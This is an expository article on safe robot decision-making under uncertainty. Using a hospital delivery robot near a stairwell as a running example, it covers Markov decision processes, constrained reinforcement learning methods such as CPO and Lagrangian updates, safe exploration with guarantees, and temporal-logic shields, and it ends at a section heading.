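# Reinforcement learning, causal reasoning and formal methods for safe robot decision-making under uncertainty

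## Safe action selection and the three families of method

Safe robot decision-making under uncertainty means choosing actions for a robot that moves among people and objects when nobody can fully predict the results, some of which could injure someone or wreck the robot. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, lists imperfect models of the robot's dynamics, noisy sensors, and other agents whose plans are unknown among the sources of uncertainty. Three families of method address the problem. Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour by trial. Formal methods prove that a model of the system obeys a stated rule. Causal reasoning predicts what an action would bring about, rather than what usually accompanies it. The three developed largely separately, and most attempts to combine them are recent.

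### A corridor, a stairwell and a wet floor

A hospital robot might carry medicines along a corridor that opens onto a stairwell on one side, halfway down. Cleaners sometimes leave the floor wet, which can make the robot's wheels slip.

A document-delivery robot in service at the city council building in Gumi, South Korea, had much the same accident on 20 June 2024, when it fell about two metres down a staircase and stopped working. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs*, officials saw it spinning in place just before the fall, and nobody had established the cause at the time of the report. Such falls can also hurt people. AI Incident Database's *Robot in Chinese Shopping Mall Fell off the Escalator, Knocking down Passengers* describes a video in which a shopping-guide robot allegedly made its own way to an escalator, fell, and knocked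 people over.

In the corridor example, the state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, its speed and whether the floor is wet. An action is a command, such as "drive on through the lane beside the stairwell" or "cross to the far wall and go round". A policy is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Designers express the task through a reward, a number attached to each step, such as minus one for every second before the medicines arrive. They can express harm through a separate number, the cost, which is one for a fall and zero otherwise.

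States, actions, rewards and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) make up a Markov decision process (MDP), provided that the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and action a. If worn tyres make slips more likely, for example, the designer has to include tyre wear in the state. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, give the usual goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected return E[G]. The return G = Σ γᵗrₜ adds up the rewards rₜ over time, and later rewards count for less if the discount factor γ, which is at most one, is below one. Another goal in the same model is to maximise the probability that a whole run satisfies a rule, such as the robot reaching the ward without entering the stairwell.

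The robot cannot observe wetness directly, though, and must infer it from a camera. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. The policy then acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. Suppose that one floor in five is wet, and that the camera software reports "wet" on 70% of wet floors and, wrongly, on 10% of dry ones. (These numbers, like the others for the corridor, are invented.) By Bayes' rule, a "wet" report raises the probability of a wet floor from 20% to about 64%. A "dry" report lowers it to about 8%, which may still be too high for a fast pass beside the stairs. POMDPs are also harder to solve than MDPs. Badings and colleagues note that an algorithm can find an optimal MDP policy in polynomial time for reward and for reaching a target, whereas the general problem for POMDPs is undecidable,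 which means that no algorithm solves every case. Practical methods approximate, for example by limiting how much of its history the policy may use.

### Chance and ignorance

When the robot approaches a wet patch, uncertainty about whether its wheels will slip this time is called aleatoric, and uncertainty about how often wheels slip on such a floor is called epistemic. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that these are also called internal and parametric uncertainty, respectively, in work on MDPs.

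Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of slipping on each wet crossing in the lane beside the stairwell, and every slip there ends in a fall. The engineers do not know this rate, so they test on a flat floor of the same material. One slip in 50 wet crossings gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.7%, while 100 slips in 5,000 crossings give one of about 1.6% to 2.4%. The additional data remove most of the uncertainty about the rate but do not make the robot less likely to slip. Even if the engineers knew the rate exactly, the robot would fall just as often if it drove the same way.

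More of the same data cannot help there, but a new kind of measurement might. A sensor for the thickness of the water film could make some of the apparent randomness predictable, and the designers would then add film thickness to the state. Badings and colleagues concede that what counts as realistically knowable may be a matter of philosophical debate.

The distinction changes what the robot should do. Suppose that going round by the far wall takes 30 seconds longer but avoids all risk, and that the designers count a fall as a loss of 1,000 seconds in the reward. The near lane is then the better choice as long as the slip rate is below 3%. After 50 test crossings the interval for the slip rate includes 3%, so the data do not settle the choice. An ordinary MDP needs a single number for the rate, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) call a restrictive assumption in *Robust Markov Decision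 Processes*. A robust, or uncertain, MDP uses a set of possible probabilities instead, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. The highest slip rate in the set is 10.7% after 50 crossings, so the robust policy goes round, but it falls to 2.4% after 5,000, and the robust policy then takes the near lane past the stairs.

### Three meanings of "safe"

That last policy is optimal for its reward, yet the robot falls down the stairs once in every fifty wet crossings. The penalty for falling is too low. A higher penalty would change the optimal policy, but it still wouldn't specify how much risk is acceptable. To specify that, the designers need a constraint, and Brunke and colleagues sort constraints into three levels.

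The strictest requirement is a hard constraint. A function c of the state, the action and the random disturbance must satisfy c ≤ 0 at every time step. Here, this means the robot never enters the stairwell, whatever slips the model allows. If a slip can carry it one metre, it has to stay more than a metre from the edge whenever the floor may be wet, and in a narrow corridor there may be no such path. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* about a delivery drone, which cannot rule out a collision with an aircraft that behaves erratically enough. They write that where no safe action exists, the practical course is to lower the requirement.

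The second level bounds the probability of a violation over a given period, and the choice of period matters as much as the bound. Brunke and colleagues write the constraint for each time step separately. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) writes it for a whole run, so the probability that every state in the run is safe must be at least 1 − δ. If each step is safe with probability 99.9%, the probability that a run of 100 steps is safe throughout could be only 90%. Over an unlimited period, even a tiny constant risk makes a violation certain, so Könighofer and colleagues usually fix a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery charge.

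The weakest of the three constraints, E[Σ c] ≤ d, keeps the expected total cost of a run at or below a limit d. An MDP with such a constraint is called a constrained MDP and is the standard setting for safe reinforcement learning. An example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how loose the bound can be. At each step the agent may go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both the rewards and the damage. If total damage may never exceed five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay at five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. This policy meets the limit on average, but about 13% of its runs do more than ten units of damage, twice the limit.

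The second and third meanings overlap but are not equivalent, as Mestres and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of one for every time step it spends in a forbidden strip beside the stairs. The probability of entering the strip can never exceed the expected number of steps in it, so a tight limit on the expected cost also limits the probability. But a low probability does not guarantee a similarly low expected cost. A robot that enters the strip on 1% of its runs and stays for 50 steps each time has an expected cost of 0.5.

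Theorems about learning often involve another probability, which is easy to misread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the method runs meets a limit on expected cost. Individual runs of those policies may still exceed the limit.

### What each family takes in and gives back

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns a policy by practising, either in a simulator or in the real world, to maximise a reward. For example, it can learn which way of driving down this corridor earns the most reward. The robot tries actions, records the resulting rewards and observations, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The difficulty is that an unaided learner has to slip in the near lane to learn that it is dangerous when wet. Könighofer and colleagues add that penalising unsafe actions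 does not guarantee safety, even after training has ended.

Formal methods use a model and a specification, which is a rule written in a precise language such as temporal logic, for example "always not in the stairwell" or "always, if the floor is wet, then slow". Synthesis builds a controller that satisfies the rule by construction, while verification checks an existing controller. Model checking, the central verification technique, explores every possible execution of the model and either confirms that the rule holds or returns a counterexample, such as a sequence of steps that ends in the stairwell. For an MDP, it can return the probability of such a sequence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model checking from falsification, which only searches for a counterexample, so failing to find one does not prove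 that the controller satisfies the specification. In the corridor example, formal methods are used to determine whether the robot can ever enter the stairwell under its policy and, if so, how probable that is.

Causal reasoning combines data with assumptions about which variables influence which, to work out the effect of an action or show that the data cannot determine it. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether making the robot slow down would reduce slips, and its logs show more slips when the robot drives slowly. Operators may have slowed it down on wet floors, in which case wetness is a confounder, a common cause of the slow driving and the slips. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) separates three kinds of question, using the example of a car that brakes. Seeing, P(y | x), is about what an observation reveals about the situation. Doing,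 P(y | do(x)), is about whether braking hard now would avoid an accident. Imagining is about whether, looking back, the hard braking was what prevented the accident. A structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes, gives all three a precise meaning.

These methods can sit at different places around one control loop:

```
TRAINING, before service
  reinforcement learning searches for a policy;
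  formal rules can block dangerous trials;
  causal assumptions can correct misleading logs
      ↓
PLANNING, as the robot nears the stairwell
  a learned policy, a formally synthesised plan, or a
  causal prediction for each option proposes an action
      ↓
CHECK BEFORE EXECUTION, at every time step
  a safety filter passes the action or replaces it
      ↓
ACTION and new observation  →  back to PLANNING
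      ↓  (after an incident)
DIAGNOSIS
  a formal check of the log finds which rule broke;
  a counterfactual asks what would have prevented it
      →  back to TRAINING
```

A shield, for instance, is a safety filter that engineers compute from a formal specification and a finite model, and it can work both in training and in service. The Gumi fall belongs at the bottom of the diagram. Whether the robot would have stayed upstairs if it had stopped when it began to spin is a counterfactual question, and the log alone is not enough to answer it.

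### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case in the model, including those too rare to appear in testing, but no case outside it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the robot out of any state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly, nor can it protect the robot in a state the model wrongly lists as harmless. Similarly, if a proof that the robot never enters a stairwell assumes that it slips at most one metre, the proof no longer applies when spilled oil makes it slip further. The program running on the robot may also fail to meet the theorem's assumptions. Mestres and colleagues prove bounds on constraint violation for their learning algorithm and run its policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that the implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

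Simulation can test the actual program thousands of times in repeatable conditions without injuring anyone. It is useful for exposing failures and comparing two methods on identical corridors, but its physics is approximate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) warns that a policy can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors. Several of its examples apply directly to the corridor. Ground robots meet variations in friction that simulators leave out or reduce to simple random noise, contact models simplify the change from gripping to slipping, and simulated people tend to follow fixed patterns of movement. A simulated slip rate therefore depends partly on values the programmer chose. The paper also distinguishes the reality gap, which is the mismatch between the two environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does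 in each. A robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap, but measuring the performance gap requires trials on hardware.

Laboratory trials include real friction but have too few runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that robot manipulation studies usually run 10 to 60 trials and often don't address statistical validity. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that with ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 30 percentage points either way. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 356 trials of each policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026), and more if the trials are not independent because they share a setup or an operator. Rare harm is even harder to measure, since sixty crossings without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall rate of almost 5%. Simulated runs can replace some of the real ones, but the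 method described in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) saves at most a quarter of the hardware trials, and only when simulated and real results correlate strongly. The test conditions also matter, because a hundred crossings of one laboratory floor may not show how often the robot would fall on another. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends defining success explicitly, reporting numbers of trials as well as percentages, and stating how the test conditions relate to those of training.

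Only service provides evidence from the conditions that matter, with real cleaners, real patients and worn tyres, but evidence about rare events accumulates slowly. To claim with 95% confidence that the robot falls less than once in 100,000 crossings, a hospital would need about 300,000 crossings without a fall, which would take more than eight years at a hundred a day. For self-driving cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates the fatality-free distance needed to support one reliability claim in two ways. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles, while a conservative Bayesian method that also counts confidence gained before the road test requires 69 million. The lower figure is only as reliable as that earlier confidence, which has to come from the proofs, simulations and trials already described. *Assessing Safety-Critical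 Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that supporting the most demanding claims through failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing. Counting crossings also assumes that the robot and its environment stay the same, so a new floor polish or a software update in year six would cast doubt on whether the earlier crossings still count as evidence.

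## What can be proved about reinforcement learning under safety constraints

Suppose the hospital robot must choose between the near lane beside the stairwell, which takes 60 seconds, and a route by the far wall, which takes 90. It picks one at random, so its average time is 75 seconds. The near lane is 15 seconds better than that average and the far wall 15 seconds worse. Researchers call this difference the advantage A(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus the expected return of the current policy from s. A policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, runs a batch of trips, estimates the advantages from the recorded rewards, and moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction E[A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)], which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. It then repeats this with the new policy, and if only time counts,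 the robot ends up taking the near lane on every trip.

### A price on each fall

The task in a constrained MDP is to maximise the expected return J(π) while the expected total cost J_C(π) stays within the limit d. For a small MDP with known transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy. Robots with cameras and continuous motion rarely offer either, so many learning methods work with the Lagrangian instead:

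L(θ, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The nonnegative multiplier λ acts as a penalty per unit of cost. In the previous section, the designers set this penalty by hand at 1,000 seconds per fall. Here the algorithm learns it, raising λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering λ when the policy is below it.

Suppose the floor stays wet, so that the near lane causes a fall on 2% of trips and the far wall on none, and the limit is 0.01 expected falls per trip. If the robot takes the near lane on a share p of its trips, it saves an average of 30p seconds per trip and has 0.02p expected falls. Suppose p starts at 80% and λ at 1,400. One more trip through the near lane saves 30 seconds and adds 0.02 expected falls, which carry a penalty of 28 seconds, for a net gain of 2 seconds. The policy update therefore raises p, say to 90%. The batch run at 80% had 0.016 falls per trip, 0.006 over the limit,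 so the multiplier update λ ← λ + α(J_C − d), with a step size α of 50,000, raises λ to 1,700. A near-lane trip now has a net loss of 4 seconds, so the next policy update lowers p. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same calculation for a neural-network policy, using a combined advantage equal to the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.

These updates do not converge. If the robot keeps the same step sizes, after four updates it never takes the near lane, and after eight it always does, falling at twice the permitted rate. The break-even penalty is 1,500 seconds. The robot does best by always taking the near lane if the penalty is lower, and by never taking it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 1,500 seconds many policies tie, including the intended one of taking the near lane on half the trips.

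*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory to explain such swings. The multiplier adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and integral controllers react late and overshoot. PID Lagrangian control, an established remedy, adds terms for the current violation and its rate of change. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the disturbance that each policy change causes, and tighten the limit gradually instead of enforcing it at once. They report up to 74% fewer violations on simulated benchmarks. Their theorem covers how well the controller estimates disturbances in a simplified model of training, but it does not bound the falls of any particular policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a neural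 network supplies a separate multiplier for each state. This makes the oscillation worse, so the paper proposes a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation immediately.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and its successors

Even if a multiplier eventually converges, the policies the robot runs before then may violate the constraint. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proposed CPO, which they called the first general-purpose policy search method guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every iteration. Each update searches for the policy with the greatest expected advantage, subject to two conditions. The new policy's predicted cost must stay within the limit, and its average divergence from the old policy must be at most δ, a bound that defines the "trust region". The second condition is needed because the prediction uses the states that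 the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit other states.

Achiam and colleagues bound the error that remains. After an update,

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term added to d is about 1,400 times ε. If the new policy changes the expected number of falls by only 0.01 in the worst state, the theorem still allows 14 falls above the limit, which is no help for a robot that can fall at most once per trip. The paper also derives an update that would meet the constraints exactly, but notes that its steps would be too small to use, and CPO approximates it.

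In practice, CPO exceeds the cost limit by far less than the bound allows, but it does exceed it. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained CPO 20 times on each of three simulated benchmarks. It reached the highest reward of the four methods they compared, but it frequently deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

Researchers now use CPO mostly as a point of comparison. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first improves the reward and then projects the policy back onto the set of policies that meet the constraint, which avoids updates with no feasible solution. PPO-Lagrangian combines the Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler way of keeping updates small, and became a standard baseline through the Safety Gym benchmarks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes PPO-Lagrangian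 as simpler, but CPO as nearly satisfying the constraint at each update.

### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose the learning succeeds completely, and the robot takes the near lane on exactly half its trips. The expected number of falls is then 0.01 per trip, which meets the limit, and no policy that meets the limit is faster. If trips are independent, the probability of at least one fall in 100 trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The algorithm has kept the average low, as the hospital asked, but the hospital probably wanted something else.

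A chance constraint, which limits the probability of harm, comes closer to what the hospital wants. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it for the total cost as P(Σ c ≤ b) ≥ η. If the hospital demands a 95% chance of no fall in 100 trips (η = 0.95 and b = 0), a robot that chooses independently each time can take the near lane on only 2.6% of trips. Its average saving drops from 15 seconds a trip to less than one second.

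Under the chance constraint, a robot that has fallen once has already failed the requirement for that block of 100 trips, and further falls make no difference. The fastest policy therefore takes the near lane on every remaining trip. To do this, it needs a record of past falls, which the designers have to add to the state.

Tail-risk measures describe how bad the worst outcomes are. The best known, conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Under the half-and-half policy the robot falls once per 100 trips on average (assuming someone repairs it each time), but in the worst 5% of 100-trip blocks it falls about 3.4 times on average. A limit on that figure would discourage the reckless behaviour after a first fall. It would achieve much less if the designers applied it to single trips. A robot falls at most once on a trip, so if it falls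 on fewer than 5% of trips, the average over the worst 5% is 20 times the probability of a fall. The designers could get the same effect by dividing the old limit by 20.

These measures are also harder to compute and estimate. Gu and colleagues note that optimising a percentile of the return, or its mean minus its variance, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Only one run in twenty contributes directly to an estimate of the worst 5%, so a straightforward estimate needs about twenty times as many runs to get the same number of relevant ones.

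### Learning what not to try

The discussion so far concerns the policy that learning should end with, but the robot and anyone on the stairs must also be safe while it learns. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one with unlimited reward and one with unlimited loss, and it can only guess which is which because nothing it can observe beforehand tells them apart. Liaw and Plaut point out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, because losses are bounded, the environment resets, or the agent can get back to any state from any other.

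Letting an agent do nothing helps, but not always. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or commit to a policy it already has, whose reward can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that similar situations give similar rewards and that the policy is known to work in familiar ones. In one difficult case, every situation the agent meets over T rounds is at a distance T from anything it knows. Committing may then earn 1 every time or lose an amount proportional to T, and the agent can find out which only by committing. If it commits even once, it may suffer the large loss, but if it never commits, it may give up T units of reward. Its regret, the shortfall against the best possible choices, can therefore grow in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee better.

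Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is of little use to a robot that works from camera images.

### Zero violation from a known safe policy

Stronger guarantees are possible if the designers start with a policy that is strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the limit by some margin. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that such a policy is known, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that episodes have a fixed length. Its algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, so that it explores states and actions with little data, and costs pessimistically, so that it avoids policies that might exceed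 the limit. At first it runs only the starting policy. Once the data have narrowed the estimates enough, it uses a linear program to pick the most promising policy among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ the designers choose, every policy it runs satisfies the constraint, and the total regret over K episodes still grows only in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors.

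A simplified version for the corridor shows how this is possible. Going round by the far wall is strictly safe, and even if the near lane always ended in a fall, a robot that took it on 1% of trips would meet the limit of 0.01, so the robot may start by doing that. After 5,000 trips it has crossed the near lane about 50 times and, at the true rate of 2%, has probably fallen about once. The upper end of the 95% interval for the fall rate is then 10.7%, and the robot may take the near lane on about 9% of trips. After 5,000 crossings and 100 falls, the upper end is 2.4%, and it may take the near lane on about 42% of trips. The robot has learned that the near lane is dangerous by falling down the stairs a hundred times, yet every policy it followed satisfied the constraint, because the constraint limits only the average number of falls per trip.

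Liaw and Plaut identify the assumptions that make this work: a bounded loss on any one step and a known margin below the limit. Together, these assumptions let the agent explore freely with some small known probability. A bounded loss may be acceptable for a delivery robot that costs a few thousand euros, but it is harder to accept if someone is standing on the stairs.

The margin τ − c⁰ also affects the guaranteed speed of learning. In Liu and colleagues' regret bound, halving the margin doubles the leading term, and a hundredfold increase in the number of states multiplies that term by a thousand. If the designers know that a strictly safe policy exists and know its safety cost, but don't know the policy itself, the guarantee weakens from zero violation to a total violation that stays bounded however long learning lasts. Cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones in that total.

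### When safe data say nothing about the alternatives

A stricter requirement removes the option of mixing. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, require every single action to satisfy the unknown constraint, with high probability, and start the learner with a set of actions known to be safe. They prove that safe learning is impossible when three things hold:

- every action in the known set is safe;
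- for every action outside it, some constraint that agrees with everything the learner could find out inside the set would make that action unsafe;
- the best safe action outside the set beats everything inside it by at least c* per round.

Over T rounds, any learner that keeps to the requirement then loses at least T × c*.

In a hypothetical version of the corridor, a middle lane saves 20 seconds per trip and has a fall rate of 0.1%, and no route may have a fall rate above 1%. The middle lane is allowed, but the robot does not know that. If the engineers assume no link between the middle lane's fall rate and what happens by the far wall, no number of trips by the far wall can justify trying the middle lane. The robot always goes the long way and loses about 56 hours over 10,000 trips. Sridharan and Yoo study online learning, where actions do not change a lasting state, and leave reinforcement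 learning to future work. The problem seems unlikely to get easier when an action can also put the robot in a place it cannot leave.

The robot can learn about one place from the other if an assumption connects them. If the floor is the same material across the whole corridor, for example, harmless slips by the far wall provide some information about the middle lane. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that small changes in state and action cause only limited changes in the motion and in the cost. The algorithm starts with a set of safe policies and first runs those that reduce its uncertainty most. It then adds a new policy if it is close enough to one already known to be safe by some margin. In effect, the robot moves a few centimetres nearer the stairs at a time. Nothing can replace the initial set, and As and colleagues write that without any prior knowledge, "ensuring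 safety is unrealistic".

### Prior policies as a fallback

*ActSafe* spends its first phase exploring without regard to the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) removes that phase with an algorithm called SOOPER, which relies on a cautious policy obtained beforehand from a simulator or old data. Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far on the trip to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the robot took the proposed action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the robot has incurred no cost so far, the limit is 0.01 and the forecast for entering the near lane is 0.107, the robot would go round.

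Between trips, SOOPER trains the next policy inside a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated trip ends whenever the real robot would have handed control to the cautious policy, and the reward for ending there is a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would have earned. The learner therefore looks for ways to do better without triggering the handover, and bonuses for uncertain states lead it to collect data that widen its range of safe policies.

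Wendl and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every episode's policy keeps the expected cost within the limit, and that the average regret per episode shrinks to zero. The proofs rest on the following assumptions:

- Disturbances to the motion are independent Gaussian noise with a fixed variance.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change at limited rates as state and action change, and the designers know the limits.
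- The unknown dynamics belong to a known family of smooth functions, with a known bound on their complexity. This is what lets data from one place inform predictions about another.
- The cautious policy meets the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that the designers consider possible before training.

The learned model must also be calibrated, so that its stated error margins contain the truth with high probability.

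Some of these assumptions are hard to meet in the corridor. A cost of one for a fall and zero otherwise jumps at the edge of the top step, so the designers would have to replace it with one that rises gradually. The last assumption moves much of the difficulty to an earlier stage, when someone has to decide how wrong the simulator could be. If the real floor is more slippery than anything they allowed for, the theorem no longer applies and the fallback may be unsafe.

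The algorithm has nonetheless done well in trials. It stayed within its limits on all five simulated tasks in which Wendl and colleagues changed the dynamics after training the cautious policy. They also trained it on a remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its cautious policy and satisfied the cost constraint throughout. The implementation takes its error margin from the disagreement among several neural networks. Nobody has proved that this margin is calibrated, so the car results support the implementation more than the theorem. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to bound the probability of entering particular states, such as a stairwell, and how to learn without resetting the robot between episodes.

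### Testing a simulated policy before it drives

In Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, a policy known to be safe keeps running in the real environment while designers train a candidate in simulation by any means. The candidate replaces the running policy only after passing a statistical test on data from that policy. Designers therefore don't need to know how wrong the simulator could be.

The test reweights recorded trips. If the current policy takes the near lane on 5% of trips and the candidate would do so on 10%, each recorded near-lane trip counts double and each far-wall trip counts slightly less than once. The weighted average of the costs estimates the candidate's expected cost before it has driven. Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on that expected cost, which remains valid however often the engineers check, and promotes the candidate when the bound falls below the limit.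 Each test uses part of a fixed allowance for error, and the total used never exceeds that allowance. The probability that any policy in an unlimited sequence of updates exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most α (7.5% in the experiments) plus the probability that the first policy was unsafe (2.5%).

A bad simulator can produce candidates that fail or need more data to pass, but it cannot invalidate this guarantee. The theorem assumes bounded costs, a safe initial policy, and independent trips under unchanging dynamics. It also assumes that the engineers did not train or choose the candidate using data from the current policy, so an engineer who studies this month's logs to improve the simulator violates this assumption.

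The most restrictive assumption is a known upper limit on the weights. The weights multiply across the decisions in a trip, so a candidate that is only 1.1 times as likely as the current policy to take each of 100 recorded actions gives that trip a weight of almost 14,000. The candidate therefore has to stay close to the current policy. If Dejavu cuts off weights that are too large, its estimate of the cost becomes too low and the candidate looks safer than it is, although this can be partly detected from the data. If the current policy never takes the near lane, reweighting cannot evaluate a candidate that does. This is Sridharan and Yoo's obstacle again, and it can be overcome only if the current policy already takes that lane occasionally.

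Collecting data is the main burden. If the candidate that takes the near lane on 10% of trips is treated as a single decision with weights of at most two, Tangri and Calliess's formulas give an average of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 recorded trips before the first test passes. Over those trips, a robot running the policy in service would be expected to fall two to four times.

In its three benchmarks, which used a second simulator in place of the real environment, Dejavu met its guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One of these, SPiDR, penalises a policy for entering states where randomised simulators disagree. "Safe" here refers to the expected cost. To keep the chance of a fall in 100 trips to 5%, a hospital would have to certify its robot at about a twentieth of the 0.01 limit, which takes far more data.

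## Shields built from temporal logic and finite models

Most of the guarantees in the previous section limit an average, and the robot often has to fall before they hold. To build a shield, engineers write down a rule, make a finite model of the corridor, and compute which actions are acceptable in each state, all before the robot moves. The shield then checks whether each action the learner chooses is acceptable, so the learner can be any program, even a neural network that nobody can analyse.

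### Rules about sequences

Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL). It starts from atomic propositions, which are true-or-false facts such as "stairwell", "wet" or "slow", and a labelling function gives the ones that hold in each state. Manganaris and colleagues describe four operators that extend "and", "or", "not" and "implies" over time:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
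- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.

A rule for the hospital robot could be

G ¬stairwell ∧ G(wet → (X slow ∧ XX slow))

which means that the robot never enters the stairwell and that, whenever the floor under it is wet, it drives slowly for the next two steps. If the robot breaks either half, a finite log is enough to prove it. LTL rules with this property are called safety specifications, and they are what shields enforce. "F ward", eventually reaching the ward, is not one of them, because a robot that has not arrived yet may still do so. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can help with such a goal only by keeping the robot out of states that make it impossible, such as an empty battery. "Reach the ward within 30 steps" is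 a safety specification again.

A small automaton can check the second half of the rule by counting the slow steps still due. It has states 0, 1 and 2 for the count, and an error state. Every wet step sets the count to 2, and every slow step on a dry floor lowers it by one until it reaches zero. A fast step while the count is above zero leads to the error state, which has no exit.

The engineers then join the automaton to the MDP by pairing each state of the robot with each value of the count. An MDP with 1,000 states gives 3,000 pairs, plus the error state. The robot can be in the same place in two pairs but have different obligations. In the combined model, following the rule means avoiding the stairwell and the error state. Model checking then computes the probability of reaching either of these, for one policy or as the lowest or highest value over all policies.

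### A game against the worst case

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) models the situation as a game without probabilities. The robot picks an action, and an imagined opponent, representing slippery floors and other people, picks the worst outcome the model allows. An action is acceptable only if the robot can avoid the bad states from then on, whatever the opponent does.

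Say the robot comes out of a ward opposite the stairwell and heads straight for the stairs before turning. At full speed it covers one cell per step, and if it brakes on a wet floor it slides one or two cells before stopping. The algorithm works backwards from the stairs:

1. It marks the stairwell as dangerous.
2. It adds every state in which each available action has at least one dangerous outcome. A fast robot one cell from the stairs may fall whether it brakes or drives on, so the first pass adds that state.
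3. It repeats this until nothing changes. The second pass adds "fast, two cells away", because the robot may slide two cells if it brakes and is one cell away at full speed if it doesn't. "Fast, three cells away" is not added, because a robot that brakes there stops short of the stairs.
4. In every state that remains, it permits exactly those actions whose outcomes all remain too. Three cells away, the only such action is braking.

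The remaining states form the winning region. Computing this region takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, and the result makes the robot brake before anything goes wrong.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. It gains up to two litres a second while its valve is open and loses up to one litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because the three seconds it must stay open could add six litres. The game had 602 states, and synthesis took less than a second.

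Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded robot never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. The drawback is that a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one. If that leaves the robot with no acceptable action, no shield exists.

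### Thresholds on probability

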